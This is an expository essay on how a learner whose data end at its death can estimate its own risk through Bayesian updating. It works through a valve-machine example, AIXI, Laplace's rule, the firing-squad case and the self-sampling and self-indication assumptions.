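# What a survivor can learn about its own risk of death: Bayesian inference when the data stop at death

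## The problem: a learner whose observations end when it dies

Bayesian inference is a method for revising beliefs, expressed as probabilities, as observations come in. Statisticians use it to estimate quantities such as the failure rate of a pump, and AI theorists use it to describe how an ideal agent would learn about an unfamiliar world. A learner that uses it to estimate its own risk of death faces an obstacle, because it receives data only while it is alive and so can never observe that a danger has killed it. A species that searches the geological record for catastrophes faces the same obstacle, because it would not exist to find evidence of one that had wiped it out.

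Consider a machine that opens a gas valve once an hour. Its valve came from a batch containing both sound and faulty valves. A sound valve never causes an explosion, while a faulty one has a one-in-ten chance, at each opening, of causing an explosion that destroys the machine. After each opening the machine writes "opened, no explosion" in its log, which now has forty such entries. What may it conclude about its valve? One answer is that forty openings without an explosion would be very unlikely with a faulty valve, so the valve is probably sound. Another is that any machine still able to read its log after forty openings will find forty such entries, whether its valve is sound or faulty, so the log is no evidence about the valve. Both answers have serious defenders. An engineer who looks after a thousand such machines doesn't face this problem, because she can also count the machines that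 exploded.

### Priors, likelihoods and hazard

The machine has two hypotheses, "sound" and "faulty". The probabilities it gives them before taking its observations into account are its prior, and the probabilities it gives them afterwards are its posterior. It gets from the prior to the posterior using the likelihood, which is the probability of its observations under each hypothesis.

An observation unrelated to survival shows how this works. Before the first opening, the machine pressurises the valve and listens. Suppose that 60 per cent of faulty valves and 20 per cent of sound ones hiss under pressure, and that the machine's prior probability of a fault is 50 per cent. Out of a hundred valves, thirty of the fifty faulty ones and ten of the fifty sound ones would hiss. The machine hears a hiss. Thirty of the forty hissing valves are faulty, so its posterior probability of a fault rises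 to 75 per cent. If it had heard nothing, the posterior would have fallen to a third, because twenty of the sixty silent valves are faulty.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, states the general rule that evidence shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it. Only the ratio of these likelihoods matters, here 60 to 20. If the two hypotheses had made a hiss equally likely, hearing one would not have changed the machine's probabilities. Much of the argument about survival is over whether "I am still running" is uninformative in the same way.

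The other quantity in the problem is the hazard, the probability of dying in the next period given survival up to now. A faulty valve has a hazard of one in ten per opening, and a sound valve has none. Even when the hazard is constant, the chance of having survived falls with each opening. A machine with a faulty valve has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten openings and about a 1.5 per cent chance of surviving forty. The hazard can also change over time, as when a seal wears and makes each opening more dangerous than the last.

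### The loop of actions and observations

The formal work on this subject models an agent and its environment as interacting in a loop. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and usually a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the agent's history. A hypothesis about the environment is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action.

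Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example in which an agent's interaction with its environment can end. The agent has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each use has a one-half chance of ending the interaction, in which case that step gives no reward. Rewards at the first step have a weight of one half, and the weight halves with every step after that. Always taking the safe action is then worth 1 in total, while always taking the risky one is worth two thirds, so an agent that knows these rules will choose the safe action and stay alive. A Bayesian agent can therefore handle the possibility of death if it is told the hazard, but it runs into trouble when it has to learn the hazard itself.

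The agent that most often appears in this literature is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as an idealised account of general intelligence. In the informal description given by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate. Its prior favours simple environments, with probability falling exponentially as the length of an environment's shortest description grows. It updates that prior by Bayes' rule as percepts come in, and it plans its actions to maximise expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but some algorithms approximate it. AIXI cannot consider itself part of the environment it models, which matters for the question of death, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI itself is not.

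### Death as the end of the data

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the end of this loop, after which the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. An agent in this framework is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action, so it cannot choose another action if the next percept never comes. A hypothesis can allow for death by giving the possible next percepts probabilities that add up to less than one. The remainder is the probability that no percept comes.

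The definition is useful because it doesn't depend on bodies or consciousness, so it fits a civilisation that keeps records as well as a machine with a log. It does require death to be permanent. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts death with suspension, in which somebody switches the agent off and later back on. A suspended agent finds a jump in its experience when it resumes, and after enough jumps it can reason about them, much as a person who has recovered from a coma can. The same work argues that no amount of past experience is enough to let an agent reason about a permanent stop if it was built to assume an endless loop.

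Because a learner stops collecting data when it dies, its data are a filtered sample. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, Bostrom (2002) illustrates such filters with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If the net cannot hold smaller fish, the catch is no evidence that the pond has none. The filter here is the net. Bostrom calls it an observation selection effect when the filter is the observer's own existence, since an observer must exist to collect data.

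More data of the same sort does not necessarily help. Bostrom imagines asking every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. All of them answer yes, so the person asking learns nothing about how easily such life evolves. This holds only if that person does not know both how many species replied and how many planets there are, because the ratio of those two numbers would be very informative. A poll of every machine still running at hour forty would likewise return identical logs, but the engineer has an advantage over her machines because she knows that a thousand of them started.

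### Two claims under one slogan

People often say that AIXI, and Bayesian agents more generally, cannot learn that they are mortal. A commenter under the post *Anthropically Blind* calls Solomonoff induction, the predictive half of AIXI, "incapable of reasoning about its own death". The best-known illustration comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the reference page *Anvil Problem* quotes as saying that AIXI will sooner or later drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

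Bensinger (2014) argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that for any program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen so far and then halts, there will always be a simpler program that reproduces the same past and continues with more of the same. AIXI favours simpler programs, so it will favour the one that continues. People can watch others die and conclude that they themselves are the same kind of thing, which AIXI cannot do.

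That argument is about AIXI's prior and the hypotheses available to it. Martin and colleagues instead include environments that may stop sending percepts among AIXI's hypotheses from the beginning. If an agent does give some real probability to a hypothesis on which it can die, whether it can learn anything about the danger from surviving is a separate question. People use the same slogan for two contradictory claims about this.

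In one version of the problem, surviving does not change the agent's beliefs about the danger. A machine that starts with even odds that a valve is faulty still gives even odds after opening it four thousand times. The post *Learning Russian Roulette* describes a player who refuses to update on having survived. The odds between the player's hypotheses never change, so the player has to rely entirely on "having the right prior".

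In the other version, the beliefs do change, but only towards safety. Martin and colleagues find that each time AIXI survives a step that might have killed it in a risky environment, its confidence in a safe environment rises relative to the risky one. Only its death could shift its beliefs the other way, and it cannot learn from that. In the listening test, by contrast, a hiss raised the machine's belief in a fault to 75 per cent and silence lowered it to a third, and the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs, was the original 50 per cent. Opening the valve also has two possible results, but the one that would raise the belief in a fault destroys the machine, so the machine can observe only the one that lowers it.

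One slogan covers both claims because, under either, surviving never makes the agent think its situation is more dangerous. But the difference is large for an agent that starts out rightly afraid, because its fear lasts indefinitely if its beliefs stay the same and fades if they drift.

Whether the machine's belief changes depends on how it computes the likelihood. If it counts survival as evidence, the likelihood includes the probability of having survived. The forty-line log then has a probability of about 1.5 per cent if the valve is faulty and 100 per cent if it is sound, so the belief changes. If the machine takes survival as given, it computes the likelihood only among histories in which it survives. The log has forty quiet lines in all of those histories, so its probability is 100 per cent under both hypotheses and the belief does not change. The choice affects only what survival itself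 contributes, and a hiss is good evidence of a fault either way.

Thomas defends counting survival as evidence, because what we ought to think depends on the evidence we actually have, and it doesn't matter in itself that other evidence would have been hard to have. For the opposing view, Thomas quotes a 2005 note in *Nature* by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom. They wrote that if intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to arise, the Earth's survival for that long does not allow us to reject, with 99 per cent confidence, the hypothesis that something typically sterilises a cosmic neighbourhood like ours every thousand years.

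The two positions can be hard to tell apart in ordinary conversation. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight imagines someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months without an accident and announces that the hobby is perfectly safe. The obvious retort is "If you'd died, you wouldn't be here." Taken literally, this means that the juggler's record is no evidence, because survival is taken as given. Dynomight thinks people who say it usually mean that a few months of survival are weak evidence, too little to outweigh the strong reasons there already were to think the hobby dangerous.

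### What survival shows and what to expect next

Discussions of this problem tend to confuse what the machine can learn about the valve from having survived with how likely the next opening is to destroy the machine. Past survival changes how probable the machine thinks each hypothesis about the valve is. The probability that the next opening destroys the machine is the average of the hazards under those hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities.

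A machine that treats its survival as given learns nothing about the valve from its log, so it remains at even odds after forty openings. It should still assign a probability of 5 per cent, half of one in ten, to being destroyed at the next opening. Taking survival as given is a rule for interpreting the record up to now, and it does not imply that the record will continue. Someone who infers "I shall find myself alive next time" from "whenever I check, I find myself alive" has added a premise about the future, which must be defended separately.

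The two answers can also differ when there is nothing left to learn. A machine that knows exactly how fast its seal is wearing learns nothing about the seal from another quiet hour, yet it should expect the next opening to be more dangerous than the last. The expected danger also depends on the action. If all forty openings took place at low pressure and the machine is about to try high pressure, even a reader who counts every line of the log as evidence must first decide how relevant the low-pressure record is to an opening at high pressure.

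## Computing the update in both ways

Suppose an agent faces the same unknown hazard h in every period. It has survived n periods and has no other data. The probability of surviving one period is 1 − h, so the probability of surviving all n is (1 − h)^n, which is the likelihood if the agent counts survival as evidence. If it takes survival as given, the likelihood is 1 for every h below 1.

Statisticians face the same choice when they analyse a result only because it passed a filter, as when they follow up a drug trial because it looked promising. Rasines and Young (2020) write out both updates in *Bayesian Selective Inference*. The ordinary posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The adjusted posterior divides that product by the probability, under each hypothesis, that the data would have passed the filter. When an agent's only datum is its own survival, the datum and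 the filter are the same event, with probability (1 − h)^n. Dividing the likelihood by that probability leaves 1, so the adjusted posterior equals the prior.

Other data do not cancel in this way. A hiss followed by forty quiet openings has a likelihood of 0.6 × 0.9^40 if the valve is faulty, and dividing by 0.9^40 leaves the 0.6 from the listening test.

### An unknown constant hazard

To compute the update with either likelihood, the agent needs a prior over h. A common choice when nothing is known is the uniform prior, which treats every hazard between 0 and 1 as equally probable. Averaged over that prior, the chance of surviving n periods is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of surviving n + 1 is 1/(n + 2). For an agent that has already survived n periods, the chance of surviving one more is the second number divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(n + 2). Its chance of dying in that period is therefore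 1/(n + 2), which is also the mean of its posterior over h.

An agent that counts its survival as evidence starts with a mean hazard of 50 per cent, which falls to 1 per cent after 98 periods. An agent that takes its survival as given keeps the uniform prior, so its mean hazard is still 50 per cent. Their estimated chances of survival differ by a larger factor over longer horizons. For surviving another 99 periods, the first agent's estimate is 50 per cent and the second's is 1 per cent.

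The formula 1/(n + 2) comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it to calculate the chance that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reports that Laplace believed the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put this chance at one in 1,826,215.

The estimate falls although the danger has not changed. In *The Lindy Effect*, a study of why things that have lasted long tend to last longer still, Ord (2023) writes, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." A quiet period is less likely when the hazard is higher, so each one shifts the agent's probability towards lower hazards.

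The estimate can fall even while the true hazard rises. Suppose the machine's seal wears, so that its hazard grows as a known power of time, multiplied by an unknown scale. Ord finds that, with a uniform prior on the scale, the evidence for a small scale outweighs the wear in the long run, so the expected hazard still falls. This result doesn't hold if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for humans late in life. It also requires a prior that allows hazards arbitrarily close to zero. An agent that is certain its hazard is at least 1 per cent will never estimate it at less, however long it lives.

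### The valve, with two hypotheses

The machine with the gas valve has a simpler problem because it considers only two hazards, zero for a sound valve and 0.1 for a faulty one. It starts at even odds and, if it counts its survival as evidence, multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.9 after each opening it survives. After one opening the odds are 0.9 to 1, so the probability of a fault is 0.9/1.9, or 47.4 per cent. After fifty openings the odds are 0.9^50 to 1, or about 0.005 to 1.

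| Openings survived | Probability of a fault, counting survival | Danger of the next opening, counting survival | Danger of the next opening, taking survival as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 4.7% | 5% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.15% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 5% |

A single survival is weak evidence that the valve is sound, since a faulty valve would also have held nine times in ten. With repeated survivals, the odds that the valve is faulty halve about every six and a half openings.

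Rasines and Young credit the statistician Harville with observing that dividing by the chance of passing the filter is equivalent to an ordinary update from a different prior, one that gives extra weight to hypotheses under which passing was unlikely. For the machine at fifty openings, the extra weight on a fault is 1/0.9^50, or about 194. A machine that takes survival as given and starts at even odds therefore reaches the same belief as one that counts survival as evidence but starts at 194 to 1 in favour of a fault. These equivalent starting odds grow with every opening; at ten openings they were less than 3 to 1.

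### The missing half of the update

When the machine counts its survival as evidence, its belief in a fault falls every time it looks. This seems to break a basic rule of Bayesian inference. If an agent knows that tomorrow's evidence will lower its belief, it should have lowered it already.

The rule holds once the explosion is included among the outcomes. Before the first opening, the machine's chance of surviving is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.95. If it survives, the probability of a fault becomes 0.474. If it explodes, which has a chance of 0.05, the valve must have been faulty, so the probability becomes 1. The weighted average is 0.95 × 0.474 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.5, which is the prior. The large increase after an explosion offsets the small but much more likely decrease after survival. Only the engineer can make the update to 1, when she finds the wreckage, because the explosion destroys the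 machine.

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, a paper on testing statistical software, gives the general law behind this sum.

That 2018 paper shows that, for any model, averaging the exact posteriors over all the data the model could generate gives the prior. This is useful for checking an analysis, since any discrepancy between the average and the prior points to an error. Someone who ran this check on surviving machines alone would get an average of 47.4 per cent and wrongly suspect an error.

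The same calculation works over fifty openings. If 500 of a thousand machines are faulty, about 503 will still be running at the end, each with a 0.5 per cent probability of a fault. The other 497 certainly had faulty valves, so the average probability of a fault across all thousand is still 50 per cent.

### Which survivors have accurate beliefs

An agent's beliefs are calibrated if the things it considers, say, 20 per cent likely turn out to be true about 20 per cent of the time. Whether a survivor's beliefs are calibrated depends on which other agents we group it with.

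After fifty openings, about 503 machines are still running, including all 500 sound ones and an average of 2.6 faulty ones. The faulty machines make up 0.5 per cent of the survivors, which matches the probability of being faulty that a machine calculates if it counts survival as evidence. A machine that takes survival as given calculates 50 per cent, about a hundred times too high. Counting survivors also agrees with the formula for the uniform prior. If a million agents have hazards spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 10,101 will be alive after 98 periods and 10,000 after 99, a loss of 1 per cent, as the formula predicts.

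The two or three faulty machines in the group have always had a true hazard of 10 per cent per opening. Each machine's estimate started at half the true figure. After fifty openings it is about one two-hundredth of the true figure, and another quiet opening will lower it further. With the uniform prior, an agent whose true hazard is 0.1 overestimates it fivefold at first, is exactly right after eight periods, and underestimates it tenfold after 98. Only about one such agent in 30,000 survives that long, which keeps the average accurate but does not correct that agent's own estimate.

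Rasines and Young found the same pattern in a simulation. They drew observations around a fixed true value, kept only the positive ones, and computed intervals meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The intervals achieve this rate when averaged over the prior, but they did very badly for low true values, even at a value where 13 per cent of observations passed the filter. Rasines and Young expect most Bayesians to find this too extreme, and the adjusted posterior performed much more evenly in their test. For an agent whose only data is its own survival, however, the adjustment removes all the data. A faulty machine that takes survival as given underestimates its danger by half however long it runs, and a sound one keeps assigning the same probability to an explosion that cannot happen.

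Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, uses an example about students to work out when each update is correct. Ability in the population has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A student's mark is ability plus random error with the same standard deviation, and a college admits everyone with a positive mark. For a student with a mark of 1, a professor at the college should estimate an ability of 0.5, the same as if there had been no admission rule, because the college has rejected most weak students. A high-school teacher has a random student from the whole population, but only positive marks may be used, so every student, weak or strong, ends up with a positive mark. The teacher's best estimate for a student with a mark of 1 is only 0.10.

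The same reasoning applies to the valves in two imaginary factories. The first factory draws a valve from the mixed batch, builds a machine and runs it. If the machine explodes, the factory draws a fresh valve and tries again, until a machine gets through fifty openings. The survivor should count its survival as evidence, because across many such factories only 0.5 per cent of survivors have faulty valves. The second factory chooses a valve design once, by tossing a coin, and after every explosion builds another machine to the same design until one gets through. With the faulty design this takes about 194 attempts on average, but it always succeeds eventually. The survivor should therefore take its survival as given, because half of the survivors across many such factories have faulty valves.

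A lone survivor often has no equivalent of the factory, and much of the dispute over whether survival counts as evidence is about which case the survivor resembles. Rasines and Young point out that the sampling process needed to settle this may not be well defined.

All of this assumes the prior matches the population. Suppose 90 per cent of the batch is faulty, but the machines still start at even odds. After fifty openings, 4.4 per cent of the survivors have faulty valves, nearly nine times the 0.5 per cent they calculate. Simulations run from the machine's own prior would not reveal the mistake. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (2026) makes the general point that such checks measure whether a prior is consistent with its own posterior, "never its fidelity to the truth". The engineer could find the mistake by counting explosions, but a surviving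 machine has no explosions in its data.

### Deaths at a fixed time

Two different constant hazards give different chances of surviving each period, so an agent that counts its survival as evidence can always tell them apart eventually. It cannot distinguish some other pairs of hypotheses. Suppose the valve may contain a hidden timer that will blow up the machine at exactly the hundredth opening. Through the ninety-ninth opening, "I die at opening 100" and "I never die" both make survival certain, so their likelihoods are equal and the odds between them stay at the prior. The hundredth opening is the first that could separate them, but if the timer is real, the explosion will destroy the machine before it can record the result.

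Survival rules out the dates of death that have passed, but it doesn't change the weights of later dates relative to never dying. For example, an agent might start with a weight of 1/2 on never dying and 1/2 × 1/(T(T + 1)) on dying at step T, for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since 1/(T(T + 1)) equals 1/T − 1/(T + 1), the terms from step t onwards add up to 1/t. When the agent is about to take step t, the remaining weight on dying is therefore 1/2 × 1/t, against 1/2 on never dying, so the probability of ever dying is 1/(t + 1). This probability falls from 1/2 at step 1 to 1/101 at step 100.

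Meanwhile, the odds of dying at step 100 against never dying have stayed at 1 to 10,100. The probability of dying at step 100 has nearly doubled, from about 1 in 20,200 to about 1 in 10,200, because surviving the earlier dates shifted their weight to the remaining hypotheses. So the agent grows steadily more confident that it will live for ever without learning anything about whether step 100 will kill it. Its confidence comes entirely from how the prior spread the weight over the dates. If the prior had put all of the weight for dying on step 100, the agent would have stayed at even odds right up to that step.

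Hutter obtains the same figures from a prior that looks quite different, with half the weight on a hazard of exactly zero and the other half spread uniformly over all constant hazards. The figures match because an agent with a uniform prior over its hazard has a probability of 1/T − 1/(T + 1) of dying at step T, the same weight that date T had in the list of dates. An agent therefore cannot learn from how long it has survived whether it faces an unknown constant hazard or a date fixed in advance and drawn from that list.

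The equivalence creates a difficulty for taking survival as given, because the result then depends on how the agent divides up its hypotheses. If the agent describes its mortality as an unknown constant hazard, every hazard below 1 leaves some histories in which it survives, so all the likelihoods are 1 and the probability of ever dying stays at one half. If it describes its mortality as a list of possible dates of death, the dates already past leave no such histories. The agent has to drop them, and the probability of ever dying falls to 1/(t + 1), just as if it had counted survival as evidence. Counting survival gives the same answer under both descriptions, which made identical predictions at the outset.

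An agent that gives no weight to immortality can never come to believe in it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and a prior of zero stays zero. If all the weight is on the list of dates, the probability of eventual death is 1 at the start and still 1 after a million steps. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses this "zero prior problem" using ravens. Under a uniform prior on the proportion of black ravens, "all ravens are black" still has a probability of zero after a million ravens have been observed, all of them black.

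The agent can still learn that death is unlikely to come soon. In the uniform case, after 98 periods its chance of dying at the next step has fallen to 1 per cent, and the probability that its hazard is below 1 per cent has risen to 63 per cent. If half the prior weight is on immortality, Hutter's formula gives a 0.01 per cent chance of dying at the next step after the same record.

### When belief stays at the prior

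The statement that a survivor's beliefs stay at its prior can mean several things, which hold under different conditions:

- Every probability stays where it started, however long the agent lives. This requires that the agent takes survival as given, has no other data, and considers only hypotheses that leave it some chance of having survived so far.
- The odds between two particular hypotheses stay where they started. This happens under either update if both hypotheses made survival equally likely up to now, as with a timer that has yet to go off, or a valve that the machine never opens. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can go on believing a cliff is deadly because it never jumps.
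- A probability of exactly zero or exactly one does not move, under either update.
- The estimate of a constant hazard never goes below the lowest hazard that the prior allows, even if the agent counts survival.
- The average of the possible posteriors equals the prior. This is true of an agent that counts survival, provided that the average includes the outcomes in which it dies.
- Disagreements between agents persist in the odds. Survival multiplies the odds of two agents by the same factor if both count it and consider the same two hazards. A machine that began at 10 to 1 in favour of a fault, where its neighbour began at even odds, still has ten times its neighbour's odds after fifty openings. It puts the probability of a fault at 4.9 per cent, and its neighbour puts it at 0.5 per cent.

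## Deciding whether survival counts as evidence

In the two factories, it was easy to say what a survivor should believe, because each factory's rule for replacing destroyed machines determined how many survivors had faulty valves. Most survivors have no such rule to reason from, so a species that finds no fatal catastrophe in its past must decide on other grounds whether to include its survival in the likelihood. Philosophers have argued about this mostly through invented cases, and different cases support opposite answers.

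### The prisoner and the firing squad

The argument for taking survival as given compares a survivor looking at its own record to someone fishing with a net that can hold only large fish. The survivor could only have found that it survived, just as the person fishing could only have caught large fish.

A case made famous by the philosophers John Leslie and Richard Swinburne seems to refute this. Twelve expert marksmen fire twelve rounds each at a prisoner, and all 144 shots miss. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, since a hit would have killed him. Yet his survival should make him suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

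Leslie and Swinburne were addressing a larger argument, that the apparent fine-tuning of the constants of physics for life is evidence of a designer. Opponents answer that nobody could have observed constants that rule out life, so observing constants that allow it is no evidence of anything. If they are right, it seems that the prisoner can't treat his survival as evidence either.

The philosopher Elliott Sober gave this answer to the design argument and accepted that it applied to the prisoner. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, objected that Sober would then have to reject plainly correct inferences in everyday cases. Weisberg traced the error to confusion about what an agent should treat as background information when calculating a likelihood. The prisoner's survival is certain under both hypotheses if his background information includes "I am alive after the volley",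 but if it includes only "I was alive before the volley", his survival is far more probable when the marksmen meant to miss.

In a later article, Sober distinguishes the prisoner's case from the fine-tuning case by what happens over time. The prisoner existed before the shots, so he can take that as background and treat his survival as new evidence, whereas nobody existed before the constants had their values. Sober takes the fine-tuning argument to assume that the constants never change. He allows that if chance could change them from moment to moment between values that permit life and values that don't, design would arguably explain the observations better than that sort of chance.

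By this test the machine is in the prisoner's position, because it was running before it first opened the valve. Humanity's position is less clear, because it has lived through some dangers as a species but did not exist when most of the asteroids that could have prevented its evolution went by. Someone who follows Sober might therefore count humanity's survival over the last 200,000 years as evidence and take the preceding four billion years as given.

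### The evidence one has

Thomas thinks this line is in the wrong place, because even in the net example it does not matter that nothing else could have been observed. Suppose Sarah catches only large fish and does not know how big the holes in her net are. Her catch is then some evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though her net could not in fact have held one. It stops being evidence only when she learns that small fish would have slipped through the holes.

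Even that depends on how Sarah got the net. If she knows that somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are strong evidence that there are no small fish, since otherwise the designer would have made the holes smaller. In both versions, Sarah knows about the holes and could not have caught a small fish. Her evidence about small fish is weak in the first version and strong in the second, so the impossibility of catching one cannot explain the difference.

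Thomas imagines David, who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. David learns almost nothing about the diet from this, because he could have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had lived to a hundred, he would have good evidence for the diet. In either case, once he knows that they are centenarians, the absence of fatal heart attacks adds nothing. Their reaching a hundred is informative only to the extent that he did not choose them for it.

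Thomas applies this to a survivor called Jack. In each generation there is an unknown chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and in the simplest version any eruption ends life on Earth. Because Jack belongs to the nth generation, he can be sure without examining any rocks that there have been no eruptions. Life's survival to the nth generation is strong evidence that the chance of an eruption is low, and the rocks add no further evidence.

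Thomas introduces Jill to show that Jack's own dependence on Earth's luck is irrelevant. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies Earth and finds that it has gone n generations without a fatal eruption. Unlike Jack, she could have discovered that Earth was dead, so her own existence doesn't stop her from counting its survival as evidence. But the two can share everything they know except which of them they are. Both can know how eruptions work, the whole history of both planets, and that Jack and Jill both exist. Each can even know "I am either Jack or Jill".

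Jack could draw a different conclusion from Jill's only if "I am Jack" were more probable under some eruption rates than under others. Thomas sees no reason why it should be. Whatever the rate, the shared evidence leaves the same two possibilities, "I am Jack" and "I am Jill", and it is natural to consider them equally likely. Jack also doesn't know before seeing any evidence that Earth survived, because at that point, for all he knows, he might be Jill.

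The comparison works well, but it relies on Jill studying Earth because it is the planet next door. If Martian astronomers had searched thousands of planets and shown her Earth because it still had inhabitants, she would be in David's position with his centenarians, and Earth's survival would tell her little. A critic can accept everything Thomas says about Jack and Jill sharing their evidence and still ask whether that evidence includes such a search.

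### Matching belief to chance

Jill's own inference relies on Thomas's assumption that someone who supposes a coin has a chance p of landing heads should, before seeing the toss, believe to degree p that it will land heads. Applied to eruptions, the assumption makes Jill's likelihood for Earth's survival under each hypothesis equal to the chance of survival under that hypothesis. Hardly anyone would dispute the assumption for an ordinary coin, but a critic could dispute it for extinction, which also changes how many people ever live.

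In one thought experiment, a fair coin determines the population of the world. Heads produces ten people and tails produces a hundred, and Jacob is among them either way. Jacob has temporarily forgotten who he is, and gives heads a probability of one half. He then learns that he is Jacob. The probability of being Jacob was one in ten if the coin landed heads and one in a hundred if it landed tails, so his probability for heads rises to 10/11, or 91 per cent. To end up at one half, he would have to start at 1/11.

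So Jacob can match his belief to the coin's chance before he learns who he is or afterwards, but not both. Thomas chooses afterwards, because people usually know who they are when they reason about chances, and would "let the chips fall where they may" for somebody with no idea who, where or when they are. We should be able to reason about coins without first having a theory of how coin tosses affect the number of people.

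A critic may reply that Jill should apply the chances from the self-ignorant starting point, because it is the only one that does not already favour a particular person. If the critic is right, Jill's likelihood is no longer just the chance that Earth survives, and Thomas's argument fails as it stands. How much survival should change her beliefs then depends on the rule she uses to reason from her own existence.

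### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Two such rules dominate the literature. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer reasons as if she were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist in some suitable group, called her reference class. Jacob then starts at one half and finishes at 91 per cent. Under the self-indication assumption, an observer favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain. If Jacob combines this with self-sampling, he starts at 1/11 and finishes at one half. Below, "self-sampling" means the first assumption alone, and "self-indication" means both together.

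*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) gives an everyday case in which having more places really does make one's own presence more likely. An experiment has recruited an unknown number of people from a large pool, with every number from one to twenty equally probable at the outset. Someone who learns she was recruited should raise her probability that there are twenty recruits from 5 per cent to 9.5 per cent, and lower her probability that there is just one to about 0.5 per cent. Self-indication applies the same reasoning to a person's existence, as if existing were like being recruited.

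Each rule has an implausible consequence. Self-sampling supports the Doomsday argument that your place among the first hundred billion or so humans is evidence that humanity will not last long enough to produce trillions more. Self-indication cancels that effect but supports the reasoning of the "presumptuous philosopher". If one cosmological theory predicts ten trillion intelligent species and another predicts ten, this philosopher considers the first a trillion times more probable and would keep believing it despite almost any experimental evidence against it.

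A calculation about nuclear war shows what the two rules imply for survival. Suppose there is only one inhabited world, equally likely to be high-risk or low-risk. In either case, there is an even chance of a cold war, which would cause extinction with a probability of 99 per cent in a high-risk world and 10 per cent in a low-risk one. A billion people live before the time of the possible war, and another billion live after it unless the war kills everyone.

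Under self-sampling, a person who knows only this set-up gives high risk a probability of 50 per cent. She then learns that she lives after a cold war, so her world had a war and survived. The prior probability of a high-risk world with that history is 0.25 per cent (1/4 × 1 per cent), and that of a low-risk world with the same history is 22.5 per cent (1/4 × 90 per cent). Half of all people live after the war in both worlds, so her position within the population favours neither. The odds are therefore 90 to 1 for low risk, and her probability of high risk falls to 1.1 per cent.

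Self-indication gives less weight to the worlds that die, because they contain only half as many people. Most of those worlds are high-risk, so the person starts with a 43.6 per cent probability of high risk instead of 50. After learning that she lives after a war, she considers the same two surviving worlds. Each contains two billion people, so their populations don't affect the odds, and she too arrives at 1.1 per cent.

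Self-sampling and self-indication would give different answers if the surviving worlds had different populations. Suppose nine billion people are born after the war in a low-risk world that survives, but only one billion in a high-risk world that survives. A person who knows she is among the first billion born after the war has a one in ten billion chance of occupying her exact place in the low-risk world and a one in two billion chance in the high-risk one. Self-sampling therefore cuts the odds for low risk from 90:1 to 18:1, which gives high risk a probability of 5.3 per cent. Self-indication still gives 1.1 per cent, as does Thomas's premise.

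So rejecting that premise in favour of self-sampling can change the size of the update, but in this example it does not bring the probability back near the original 50 per cent.

### Full indexical conditioning

Neal wants to do without both assumptions. The results of self-sampling depend on the choice of reference class, and Neal objects that this choice expresses no belief about the world, so it should not affect such beliefs. Neal instead conditions on the fact that someone exists with exactly one's own memories, including, if necessary, details as minor as the name of one's kindergarten teacher. This leaves out the indexical information that one is that person. The results usually match those of self-indication.

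Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that Neal's method makes existence far too informative. Suppose Alice has spent her whole life in a cell and knows nothing of astronomy. Her prior for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Under Neal's method, her existence would make her 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

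The proposed remedy, full indexical conditioning, adds the information that the data being analysed are Alice's. The likelihood becomes the probability that Alice exists, multiplied by the probability of selecting her from all observers if she does. Suppose there are M observers, each with a tiny probability ε of matching Alice in every detail. The first factor is Mε and the second is 1/M, so their product is ε for any M of at least 1. If there are no observers, the likelihood is zero. Averaged over the possible values of M, the likelihood is ε times the probability that there is at least one observer. Alice's existence therefore counts only against hypotheses under which there would probably have been no observers.

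When the question is about a group within a population, the likelihood is usually the group's share of the population. If Alice knows only that she was born in Wales, and starts with no idea how the combined population of Wales and the United States divides between them, her probability that Wales is the larger rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The same calculation applies to someone who wakes after a disaster with no idea what share of people survived. Given her own survival, her probability that most people survived should rise from 1/2 to 3/4. Brewer and colleagues argue, without numbers, that the survival of a woman who seems to be the last human alive would be some evidence that a large proportion of humanity had also survived.

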